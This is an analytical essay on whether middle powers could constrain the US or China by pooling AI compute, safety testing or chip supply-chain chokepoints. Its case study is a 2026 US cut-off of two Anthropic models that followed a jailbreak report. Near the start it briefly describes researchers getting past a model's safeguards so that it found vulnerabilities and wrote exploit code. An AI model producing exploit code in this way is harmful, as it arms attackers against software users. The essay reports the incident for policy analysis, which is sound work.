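# Can an international pool of AI compute or safety capacity constrain a powerful state?

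## What a pool is, what it would constrain, and the cut-off of June 2026

An international pool of AI resources is an arrangement in which several countries place computing power, money, researchers or safety testers under a joint institution or joint rules. The idea appeals mostly to middle powers such as Japan, South Korea, Canada, Britain, France and Germany, which have real assets in AI but not enough to keep up alone with the leaders, the United States and, some months behind, China. In this debate, a powerful state is one that can build the most capable AI systems from its own resources and restrict other countries' access to them, as both leaders can. Supporters of pooling have two different aims that are easily confused. Some want to make a powerful state act differently, while others would settle for being harder to coerce.

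The question became concrete on 12 June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

### The order and the reactions to it

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They share one underlying system, but Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and repair software flaws. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had access, including operators of energy, water, health and telecommunications systems. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s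 Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the order ended the offer days later.

A report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") triggered the order. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the ban covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, and that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Reuters later saw the letter. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in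 China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Reuters story carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 export-control law, a power the department had apparently never used. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

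In the days that followed, foreign governments protested but did little else. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the affair was another reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. The Commission studied the effects on European users but announced no specific measures, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η Anthropic απενεργοποιεί κορυφαία AI μοντέλα μετά από εντολή των ΗΠΑ* (2026). The British government spent a weekend privately lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump put the prospects at "zero chance", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*.

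Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, avoided blaming anyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* (2026) quotes him as saying the mistake would be to accept the situation and not "build out and diversify". Earlier that month, his government had announced that it would help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies, according to Chan's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). That plan predates the order, so it's evidence of an existing worry rather than a response to the order.

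The leaders of the G7, seven large industrial democracies including the United States, met in Evian from 15 to 17 June and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme under which chosen countries or companies would regain access to advanced American models. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that President Macron of France called the American order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for France's own AI industry as insurance. The summit ended without an agreement on the scheme. Clubic pointed out that even with an agreement, the US government would have defined who counted as trusted and could have withdrawn that status on its own.

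No joint institution had a ready way to respond. The G7 has no models, testers or budget of its own, and the state that had issued the order was a member. The joint statement from Evian asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The European Union, by contrast, has a large market, and its rules for that market have changed how American technology companies behave. But those rules apply to companies, and Anthropic, like the Europeans, already wanted to restore access. Any pressure would have had to reach the Department of Commerce, and nobody had prepared a way to do that.

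### What ended it

Anthropic and the US government settled the matter between themselves. The company's technical staff met officials almost daily. At first Anthropic argued that the finding was trivial because its tests showed that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. *SAD ukida izvozne kontrole za Anthropicove modele Mythos i Fable*, from the Croatian outlet Bug, reports that co-founder Tom Brown then replaced chief executive Dario Amodei in the meetings, and that the company stopped arguing over whether anyone can prevent jailbreaks entirely and promised stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases.

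On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, and access to Fable 5 began returning worldwide the next day. He said he did so because Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the US government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. He kept the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also promised American agencies computing power for their tests and earlier access to its future models.

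The case that foreign pressure contributed rests mostly on timing and on Macron's argument at Evian that nobody would buy American AI if it might become unavailable at any moment. He predicted progress on access within weeks, and progress came within two. His argument also had force inside the United States, where the government was running a programme to export American AI systems to allies. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, told Axios that the order showed the strategy behind that programme no longer mattered to decision-makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

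The order of events suggests that the US government was not giving way to its allies. Officials refused Britain outright, and the first relaxation went only to American institutions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that European officials were still frustrated that day. Lutnick's published reasons concern safeguards and the risk of diversion to hostile users, and every commitment he obtained was made to the US government. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, from the US and elsewhere, had also asked him to lift the restrictions, so some of the outside pressure was domestic. Foreign complaints may have added a little to the commercial case for ending the restrictions quickly, but there is no sign that they decided the outcome.

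What happened in September supports that reading. Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September and gave access to no organisation outside the United States. Among those left out was Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and its rival OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. (The institute did get to test another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release.)

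The June cut-off was mild compared with what a powerful state could do. It lasted less than three weeks and covered two models. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available, so most customers could fall back on something slightly worse. The episode shows that the US government can cut off allies overnight without consulting them, but it is much weaker evidence of how much harm a long and general cut-off would do.

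### Why access can vanish overnight

Modern AI models run on compute, the processing power of specialised chips, mostly in large data centres. To train a model, developers feed it enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good. To run the trained model, chips in a data centre apply the finished weights to a user's request and produce an answer. Training a leading model takes a very large amount of compute for a limited time, while running it takes a smaller amount for every request, for as long as people use it. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable at the time.

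Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights on servers that are mostly in the United States and sell access over the internet. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that the ability to use the model crosses the border while the model itself does not. Lawyers disagree about whether that counts as an export, and specialists doubted that the Department of Commerce had the authority it claimed. Foreign customers cannot stockpile this access in case of an embargo, as countries can with oil.

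Open-weight models are the exception. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can download and run them, and no government can recall the copies. The best of these models are Chinese and are some months behind the frontier. A middle power that was cut off could still use them, provided that it has the chips to run them and is willing to rely on software from the other powerful state.

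### What goes into a pool

Proposals for pooling differ first in what they would pool. One option is to pool the compute used to develop models, along with the electricity, money and researchers that development requires. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a research paper on Europe, Japan and South Korea, suggests sharing major training runs and their infrastructure, because those need scale, while each country keeps control of its own applications. The members would own the resulting model and could run it on machines they control.

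Safety capacity consists of the staff, test methods, secure facilities and compute needed to judge whether an AI system is dangerous, as well as access to the system. Countries can supply all of these except access. In September, the British institute's staff and methods were as good as they had been in June, but it could not test Mythos 5.1 before release because the developer did not give it access.

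A pool can also include bargaining assets, which are things that a powerful state or its companies want and would find hard to replace. Some are chokepoints, stages of a supply chain with so few suppliers that everyone downstream stops if they withhold their goods. European, Japanese and South Korean firms supply the machines that print circuits onto chips, as well as optics, silicon wafers and the fast memory that AI chips need, and American companies depend on all of these. Access to a large market and public procurement are also bargaining assets. Pooling these assets is a looser arrangement than pooling a data centre, because they stay where they are, mostly in private hands, and the members share only a rule about when to withhold them. Brookings advises against using them this way, arguing that treating them as instruments of pressure would invite the confrontation that middle powers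 should avoid.

### Four effects on a powerful state

To constrain a state is to make it act differently from how it would otherwise have chosen to act. A pool might affect a powerful state in four ways, but only two of them would constrain it.

A pool can stop a state from acting when the pool controls something that the state needs and can't get elsewhere. Withholding chokepoint goods might stop a data centre under construction. It could not have stopped the June order, which required only a letter and the company's compliance. Many of the decisions that middle powers fear likewise use only resources that the powerful state already has at home.

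*Raising its price.* Here the state can still act, but it loses something by doing so. Suppose it would gain *B* from an action and bear a cost *C* in any case, and suppose that the pool would respond with probability *p* and inflict a loss *L*. The pool changes the decision only when

*C* < *B* < *C* + *pL*.

If *B* is below *C*, the state holds back even without a pool. If *B* is above *C* + *pL*, the state goes ahead despite the pool. A pool's size alone is a poor guide to its deterrent effect, which depends on *pL*. Members who could do great damage but would almost never agree to do it add very little to that product. In June *p* was close to zero, since no one had threatened a joint response, and *B* looked large to officials who believed they were keeping a weapon from Chinese and Russian intelligence services. The damage that Macron and Ball described was real, but it came from customers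 losing confidence one by one, and no pool had organised it.

*Making a threat ineffective.* A pool with a good model of its own would have let its members' hospitals and water companies carry on through June. That protection is roughly what Brookings asks for when it sets the aim as enough capacity and choice to keep dependence from turning into subordination. It could also constrain a state that wanted to extract a concession, since a threat that no longer hurts is not worth making. But by Lutnick's own account, the June order was aimed at someone else and was not a threat against allies, so protecting them would have given the government no reason to change its mind. It could even make the next order easier to issue, because fewer friends would complain. However, an alternative supplier also means that customers who are cut off might leave for good, which gives the government a reason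 not to cut them off. Which effect is stronger depends on how good the alternative is.

*Exposing facts.* A pool of testers can establish what a model can do and publish the result. Publishing constrains a state only through people who have power of their own, such as voters, judges, investors or other governments. The June dispute depended on whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not already get, and the public had little evidence beyond the statements of the company and the government. Foreign testers had lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, but they could still have run the older models. With the Amazon report, they could have checked Anthropic's claim that those models found the same flaws. A credible answer within days might have helped the order's critics in the United States, though whether it would have shortened the ban is a guess.

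### Where the positions part

There are four competing positions on pooling. The first camp wants middle powers to build frontier AI jointly, arguing that only their own models will free them from decisions made elsewhere. The mathematician Gitta Kutyniok, for example, called for an "Airbus moment" after the June order. A second camp wants countries to coordinate their use of the chokepoints and markets they already control, to deter harmful decisions. A third would pool safety testing and oversight, believing that trusted evidence about dangerous systems can influence governments whose AI capacity no middle power could match. The fourth doubts that any outside counterweight would work. Some in this camp would bargain for access, as Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute proposes in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Others would include the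 powerful state in the pool, as Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged at Evian when they asked for cooperation under American leadership.

They disagree about how much there is to pool, given that most of the world's AI compute is in the two powerful states, and about whether members would use what they had pooled. Whether they would depends heavily on the decision rule, which could require unanimity, so that any member can veto action, or let a director order it without the members' consent. They also disagree about whether a pool could act quickly enough. The June order took effect within hours and ended within eighteen days, before most international bodies could have called a meeting. A powerful state can also try to break up a pool by threatening some members or offering others a better deal if they leave. Britain's request for its own exemption suggests that this might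 take little persuasion.

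## The case for building frontier AI jointly

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), published seven months before the June order, makes the fullest argument for joint development. It argues that middle powers could build frontier models in partnership, and that they need to do so to protect their sovereignty, security and prosperity. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research underlies much of modern AI.

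Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries can save money by sharing the cost of training, which is the same whether ten thousand people use the model or a billion. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, so each country can cover its own. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short version of their memo published on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. If developing a model costs *F* and serving a country's own users costs *u*, a country working alone pays *F* + *u*, while one that takes a share *s* of a joint project pays *sF* + *u*. The saving, (1 − *s*)*F*, grows as frontier models get more expensive, and they expect a leading training run to cost several billion dollars by 2028.

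A book only has to be written once, but a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay *F* again for every generation of models, and also has to pay for the experiments that fail. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that no middle power could sustain the spending alone without something like a wartime economy. Members of a partnership would therefore be committing to pay indefinitely. If the partnership produced one good model and then lost its funding, it would soon fall behind the frontier again.

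### Dependency or weakness

Buying American or Chinese models would be much cheaper, but Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country that relies on them falls into *dependency*. The supplier's government could copy the country's data, degrade its service or cut it off, and the supplier's choices about values and content carry over into everything customers build on the model. A country that limits its use of AI to avoid this falls into *weakness*, as the economies, laboratories and armed forces of the countries leading in AI pull ahead. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, similarly warned in August that full dependence exposes Europe to a "kill switch" that others could use to coerce or punish it, according to The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026).

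The memo compares four ways for a middle power to obtain frontier AI:

| Route | Distance from the frontier | Sovereignty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed foreign models | Several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | Exposed to denial of service and licence limits | Low at first, with lasting dependence |
| Use open-weight models | More than six months behind, and the gap could grow | Less foreign dependence, but still some | Low |
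| Back national companies | Behind, with scattered efforts | Partial, and may require foreign owners | High, with duplicated infrastructure |
| Build jointly | Within reach | Stronger, with shared control and guaranteed access | Shared |

The comparison favours the last row partly because the other three rows describe how existing arrangements perform, while the last describes how a partnership would perform if it succeeded. Much of the case that it could succeed rests on the supply of researchers. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people from those countries who have already moved to American companies, so 87 is how many a joint project might draw on if it won them back, not how many it could start with.

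Events have since partly tested the row on open-weight models, where Abecassis and colleagues predicted that security agencies would press to stop the release of such models once they became dangerous enough. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on its most advanced AI, including the weights of some models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises easier licensing for open-source exports. Until the final rules take effect, companies must register before they transfer the listed technologies abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets this requirement as a way for Beijing to collect data before it decides what to license. So far the prediction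 is about half right. Middle powers can still download the best Chinese models, but if the draft becomes law, the Chinese government will be able to hold back some future ones.

### How the institution would work

Abecassis and colleagues want a few core sites, fewer than the number of members, because top researchers need a critical mass of colleagues and concentrated chips still train models somewhat better than scattered ones. Members could contribute money, computing time, data or staff, and might receive access and licensing rights in proportion to their contributions. Governments would oversee the project, but appointed leaders would run it without seeking consensus on each decision. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them.

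*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, works out the legal and political details more fully. The proposed institution is named after CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states have run together since the 1950s. The paper puts its budget at €30–35 billion for the first three years, mostly for data centres. It proposes a Joint Undertaking, a public–private research body that the EU can create under Article 187 of one of its founding treaties. A new treaty organisation like the original CERN would take years to negotiate, but EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that coordinates Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after the European Commission proposed it. EuroHPC has been slower to hire, and EU auditors found that it had only 36 staff in 2023.

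Each full member of this CERN for AI would have a representative on the governing board. Votes could partly reflect what each country had paid in, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint an executive director, who would choose the other directors and run the institution day to day. Full members would at first be EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and they would have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and get only cloud products and less sensitive research. The board could suspend or expel a member that leaked technology or deliberately obstructed the project.

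*Capability club*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations in early 2026, proposes a smaller start. The EU would open its planned AI gigafactories (very large data centres) to other middle powers in return for money and access to their machines. Members would also fund research into cheaper ways to reach the frontier. The club would leave AI regulation for later, because Japan, India and most other candidates currently care more about innovation. That makes the club easier to join but postpones the influence over global rules that Abecassis and colleagues count among the main benefits.

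Governments have taken some steps toward building frontier AI jointly. Canada is joining EuroHPC, according to The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG*. Canada is also investing up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian developer that announced a merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha in April, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen explained the cooperation with Canada by saying that decisions taken elsewhere can endanger businesses and essential services. The Standard's *From minerals to AI, EU and Canada to forge new alliance* (2026) adds that President Trump called the idea of a closer EU–Canada union "a hostile act".

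None of this amounts to a joint frontier project. The Commission has chosen the EUROPA consortium to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability, but 400 billion is about a fifth of the size at which China's draft controls would apply. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article in Science|Business, accuses the Commission of using the CERN label for programmes far smaller than CERN itself.

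### What a serious attempt would take

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, normally advises middle powers to make deals with the United States. Days after the June order, he set out what the alternative would require in *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), assuming that frontier AI will be decisive and that the United States can't be relied on to share it. The project he describes would cost about $500 billion over four years, mostly from national treasuries. That is roughly ten times the yearly budget of the CERN for AI plan.

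Leicht would organise the project like a private company and copy the leading American developers, since theirs is the only structure known to produce frontier models. He would also hire many of their employees, partly because they would bring unpublished techniques. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" with a skilled staff to help its ministers and the project understand each other, while staying out of the technical work. He expects the EU, Canada and Australia to form the core, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. To discourage defection, members would hand over most of their contribution at the start in a form they could not take back.

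Nearly all the chips would have to come from Nvidia, an American company, so Washington could stop the project by blocking sales. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would respond to a chip cutoff by withholding the chipmaking machines and materials that American AI needs. He hopes that Nvidia, which depends on those supplies, would then lobby Washington for the project. His plan for independence therefore relies on joint supply-chain pressure before the project has trained any models. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj argues that middle powers should pool their control over these supplies and use it to win access to American models before deciding whether to build their own.

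Leicht rejects the cheaper plan of staying a few months behind the leaders. He argues that if the United States withholds decisive models, second-best ones won't make up for the loss, and if it keeps selling them, members can buy the best. This seems too simple, because a country might buy frontier models in normal times and still want a weaker one that nobody abroad can switch off, much as a hospital keeps a generator. Leicht grants that a follower would reduce American leverage a little, but he thinks followers will find it harder to keep up as leading developers keep their best models private and use them to speed up their own research. He is no more hopeful about building at the frontier, which he expects no cabinet to approve, and readers may take his essay either as a plan or as proof that the plan can't work.

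### Pooling without chasing the frontier

Brookings accepts that middle powers won't catch up. It proposes "modular sovereignty", in which they would build shared capacity where dependence is most dangerous and keep buying the rest from American suppliers. It argues that their best opportunity is AI for factories, robots, power grids, railways and hospitals, where buyers care about who controls a system and which country's law applies to it. It also argues that members should adapt American or Chinese open-weight models where they can do so safely, instead of training another general model for prestige.

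Coalition members would receive rights to shared infrastructure and intellectual property in return for their contributions, and large allocations would need a supermajority. Members could still run national projects or work with American and Chinese companies, as long as they did not divert shared assets. Governments would also commit a fixed share of certain purchases to the coalition's suppliers. These orders would give the suppliers revenue they could borrow against and give members a reason to stay. Brookings suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese initiative that is developing models for robots. Noetra's computers will use Nvidia chips, which shows how limited the coalition's sovereignty would be.

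EU policy is closer to this than to the *Blueprint*. In her September address to the European Parliament, von der Leyen said Europe needs its own AI capabilities for national security, but argued that it can come out ahead by using AI well, even if others build the leading models (Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026)). While presenting a plan for industrial AI on 30 November, she warned that relying on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others", and she also conceded that Europe may be behind on frontier models (Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*).

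### From a joint model to a change in behaviour

Suppose a partnership did build a good model. Its most direct effect would be on a threatened cut-off. Let *M* be the value to members of the foreign frontier model, *J* the value of their joint model, and *O* that of the best open-weight model they could run. A cut-off then costs them

*M* − max(*J*, *O*),

plus the trouble of switching. The joint model reduces the loss only if it is better than what anyone can download, or if members can't rely on or trust the downloads. China's draft controls strengthen the case for it on that score. This effect is protection, and it becomes constraint only if the powerful state was using access to extract a concession.

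A country with its own source of AI could more easily refuse American demands in negotiations. Leicht told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that American negotiators brought food-safety standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain in December 2025. *Digital swing states*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, argues that a bloc able to switch suppliers could get better terms from both superpowers, including more technology transfer. If the United States dropped a demand it would otherwise have pressed, the pool would have constrained it, though only in its dealings with members. But the threat to switch has to be believable. Leicht expects that the coalition might need protectionist measures to get its own companies to use the joint model, which suggests that many of them would rather stay with the American one.

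Abecassis and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that a successful partnership would prevent the United States or China from setting the rules alone, but they say little about how. At a meeting in Ottawa in June, a policy adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development now, "nothing would happen", according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. A coalition with a frontier project could offer to limit its own training in return for limits on everyone else's. The United States and China would also need its consent, since neither would want to stop while a third developer carried on. Such an agreement would be a constraint in the full sense, because it would govern what the two countries do with their own systems. But both would first have to want an agreement, and a joint model would not make them want one.

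### One more competitor

The capability that would earn the coalition a place in those talks would also make it another competitor, giving developers who fear being overtaken more reason to cut testing short. If the coalition published its models, it would also spread dangerous abilities. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that if a follower four months behind the frontier made its models public, the Americans would have only four months to sell an exclusive product and to prepare defences before terrorists and hostile states had the same tools.

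Abecassis and colleagues reply that a public project would not have to chase market share, so it could put more work into reliability. They also argue that it would push the big companies to behave better by competing with them for leading researchers, many of whom dislike the companies' secrecy. Petropoulos and colleagues would add published safety assessments, as well as security and deployment rules that tighten as models become more dangerous.

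These replies are convincing for a project that stays behind the leaders, but weaker for one that must keep up with them to protect its members, particularly if Leicht is right that it would have to copy their methods and hire their staff. Governments that had spent hundreds of billions would also want results. In her September speech, von der Leyen called for slower frontier development and more European computing power, but those aims are compatible only if Europe's own project would slow down too. Still, several American and Chinese companies are already racing, so one more developer that stayed behind them would probably not change their pace much. The objection is strongest against a project that caught up, which is also the only kind that would deliver what the *Blueprint* promises.

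### What a joint model cannot reach

A powerful state could still use its own systems for domestic surveillance, weapons or attacks on third countries, or to speed up its AI research. A model in Paris or Toronto would not hinder any of these.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a joint project would strengthen its members' armed forces and negotiating position. Greater military strength could deter a powerful state from actions aimed at the members themselves. With their own frontier model, they could find and fix flaws in their software before an attacker exploited them, so a powerful state would gain less from attacking and might decide not to. Members would also employ people who train such models and could judge whether a rival's claims were plausible, though not what it was doing in secret. For actions not aimed at them, members could only negotiate. A rushed training run or a secret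 military programme in the United States or China would go ahead much as before unless both governments had already accepted limits.

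## The case for joint pressure through supply chains and markets

Even a secret training run needs chips, and neither the United States nor China can yet make the best ones without foreign suppliers. Supporters of joint pressure see this dependence as a source of leverage. If middle powers could withhold the machines, memory or materials needed for AI chips, they would not need a rival model to influence a powerful state, and their pressure would also affect what that state does at home. One of Chatham House's four routes to influence for middle powers is a national version of this approach, in which a country makes itself indispensable in one segment of the AI supply chain.

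### Who controls the chokepoints

The best-known chokepoint is lithography, the step in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Finer circuits need shorter wavelengths, and the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Dylan explains in *Challenges to Chokepoints* why nobody has copied them. Inside each machine, a laser strikes droplets of tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light, and mirrors with hundreds of layers then steer it through a vacuum, because air and glass absorb it. Canon has long worked on a method that stamps circuits onto the wafer instead, but the stamps wear out.

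Other firms hold similar positions elsewhere in the chain, and most of them depend on American technology in some way:

| Product | Main suppliers | American hold on it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Light source built in San Diego; production under a US Department of Energy licence |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss (Germany) | Mostly indirect, through ASML |
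| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | American software and factory tools; Micron, an American firm, also makes it |
| Fabrication of advanced AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | American chip designs, software and tools; TSMC also has factories in Arizona |
| Silicon wafers and photoresist | Mostly Japanese firms | Probably weaker, since these rely less on American designs |

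The United States turns this dependence into legal power through the *foreign direct product rule*, which lets its Department of Commerce control goods made abroad with American technology or software. The department can forbid ASML to sell to China, for example, and it could stop chips from reaching a coalition's own data centres. The rule can't force ASML to sell to an American factory, so middle powers remain legally free to withhold their goods. But the United States could respond by cutting off the parts and software that ASML needs to make anything.

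How soon withholding would hurt depends on the product. A factory that receives no new lithography machines can keep making chips with the ones it has, although ASML could withdraw the engineers who help to run them. Photoresist has a limited shelf life, so a factory without fresh supplies would have trouble making chips much sooner. Data centres that already have their chips would keep running in either case.

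Withholding also encourages the target to find other suppliers. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own producers (Bennett School, Cambridge, 2026). A coalition might therefore be able to use a chokepoint at full strength only once.

### What the Netherlands gained from its monopoly

From 2022 to 2024, the United States pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling China its better deep-ultraviolet machines, which are an older type but can still make fairly advanced chips. Dylan, who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior officials from both countries to find out whether ASML gave the Dutch any leverage.

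In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China by American makers of chipmaking tools, and a senior American official publicly called this a "down payment" to win allied support. The Netherlands did not impose controls until June 2023, and the Dutch toolmaker ASML kept shipping to China under licence after that. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

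The interviews suggest otherwise. The two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, and the Dutch withdrew licences in January 2024 after the Americans objected to the surge in shipments. The United States had meanwhile extended its own controls to some less advanced ASML machines if they contained any American content. None of the former American officials named Dutch retaliation as a reason for not using the foreign direct product rule earlier. Most said that the Biden administration had wanted to preserve its alliances, and some had worried that foreign firms would redesign their products to avoid American parts.

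The Dutch could have inflicted an enormous loss (*L* in the earlier notation for a pool's deterrent effect), but American officials treated the probability that they would do so (*p*) as close to zero. This is strong evidence about how Washington saw the Dutch, though it comes from people looking back on their own decisions. It is weaker evidence about a coalition, because the Dutch were trying to keep selling to China and were not threatening to stop selling to the United States. They also could not have threatened to withhold German mirrors or Japanese chemicals.

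Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage only if the powerful state can't easily replace the product, would lose more than the middle power from a cut-off, and can't break the middle power's resistance by escalating. A coalition would be harder to replace than the Netherlands alone, because the United States would have to replace several products at once. Its members could also share the cost of lost sales. Escalation is a harder problem, because the United States could retaliate outside the chip industry. Most countries that hold chokepoints depend on it for their defence, and nearly all of them use its financial system.

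### An agreement to stop superintelligence

The most ambitious plan for joint pressure comes from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Amadori and colleagues propose a treaty through which middle powers would try to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building AI that far surpasses human abilities.

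Their reasons are in a companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). They argue that once AI can do most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so its lead can only grow. They expect such a race to end with one country dominating all the others, a war started by a country that is falling behind, or humans losing control of AI. A middle power could ally with one of the racing countries, but it would then depend on that country to win, to keep control of its AI, and to respect the middle power's independence afterwards. They call this the "Vassal's Wager".

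Other researchers had already drafted rules for halting such a race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict and monitor dangerous AI research. The researchers acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations would not prevent open ones. Amadori and colleagues ask how other countries could press the two powers to join such a system.

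Amadori and colleagues propose an agreement that would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, no signatory would have to impose penalties or face retaliation for them. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. The precedent they cite is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it.

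The agreement would also set red lines for dangerous AI research and attach a penalty to each. As a country crossed more serious ones, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. The paper also claims that members would have a right of self-defence against extremely dangerous AI development.

All members would impose each penalty together. A powerful state would know the penalties in advance and could not blame one government for the decision. Amadori and colleagues expect this to spread any retaliation across the members. In effect, they are trying to raise *p* by settling the response before a crisis begins.

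The population threshold is harder to meet than the economic one. On rough current figures, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia have about 30 percent of the world's GDP but about 9 percent of its population. To meet the population threshold, they would need India or several other populous countries, many of which are more interested in getting AI than in restricting it. Neither threshold measures control of the chip supply chain, so a coalition could meet both without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. It would then have a large market but much less power over the supply of chips.

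### Why governments might refuse

Leicht rejects the proposal in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, though he praises its honesty about what it would take to stop the United States. He argues that each member could gain a great deal by defecting, while those that stayed could not back down partway. He calls the proposal an "impossible sell" to governments with different politics and little money to spare for a global mission. He also thinks that using chip supplies as a weapon would be "economically suicidal", although he accepts that countries might do it if AI damaged them badly enough. The "coercion shield" in his own plan would also use chip supplies this way, but only in response to an American cutoff.

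Leicht is no more optimistic about market pressure. A large market can sometimes make foreign companies change a product everywhere, because a separate version for that market would cost too much. He thinks this works best the first time, when officials can negotiate the rules quietly. Now that AI is a major political issue, he expects developers to ask the US government for help whenever a European rule becomes a serious burden.

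Amadori and colleagues answer much of this with the entry threshold and network effects. Governments could sign early at little cost, and each signature would show the others that they were not alone. Once the agreement was in force, every new member would enlarge the coalition's market and make staying out more expensive. Eventually either the United States or China could badly weaken the other by joining, so neither would want to be the last one outside.

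The threshold solves the problem of going first, but it helps much less once the agreement takes effect, when members would have to give up American AI services that many of their trading partners kept. The European governments that protested at losing two American models in June would have to refuse such models themselves. The United States could also put pressure on members one at a time, even if the treaty spread the penalties evenly. One author has conceded that the first version did not deal with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave.

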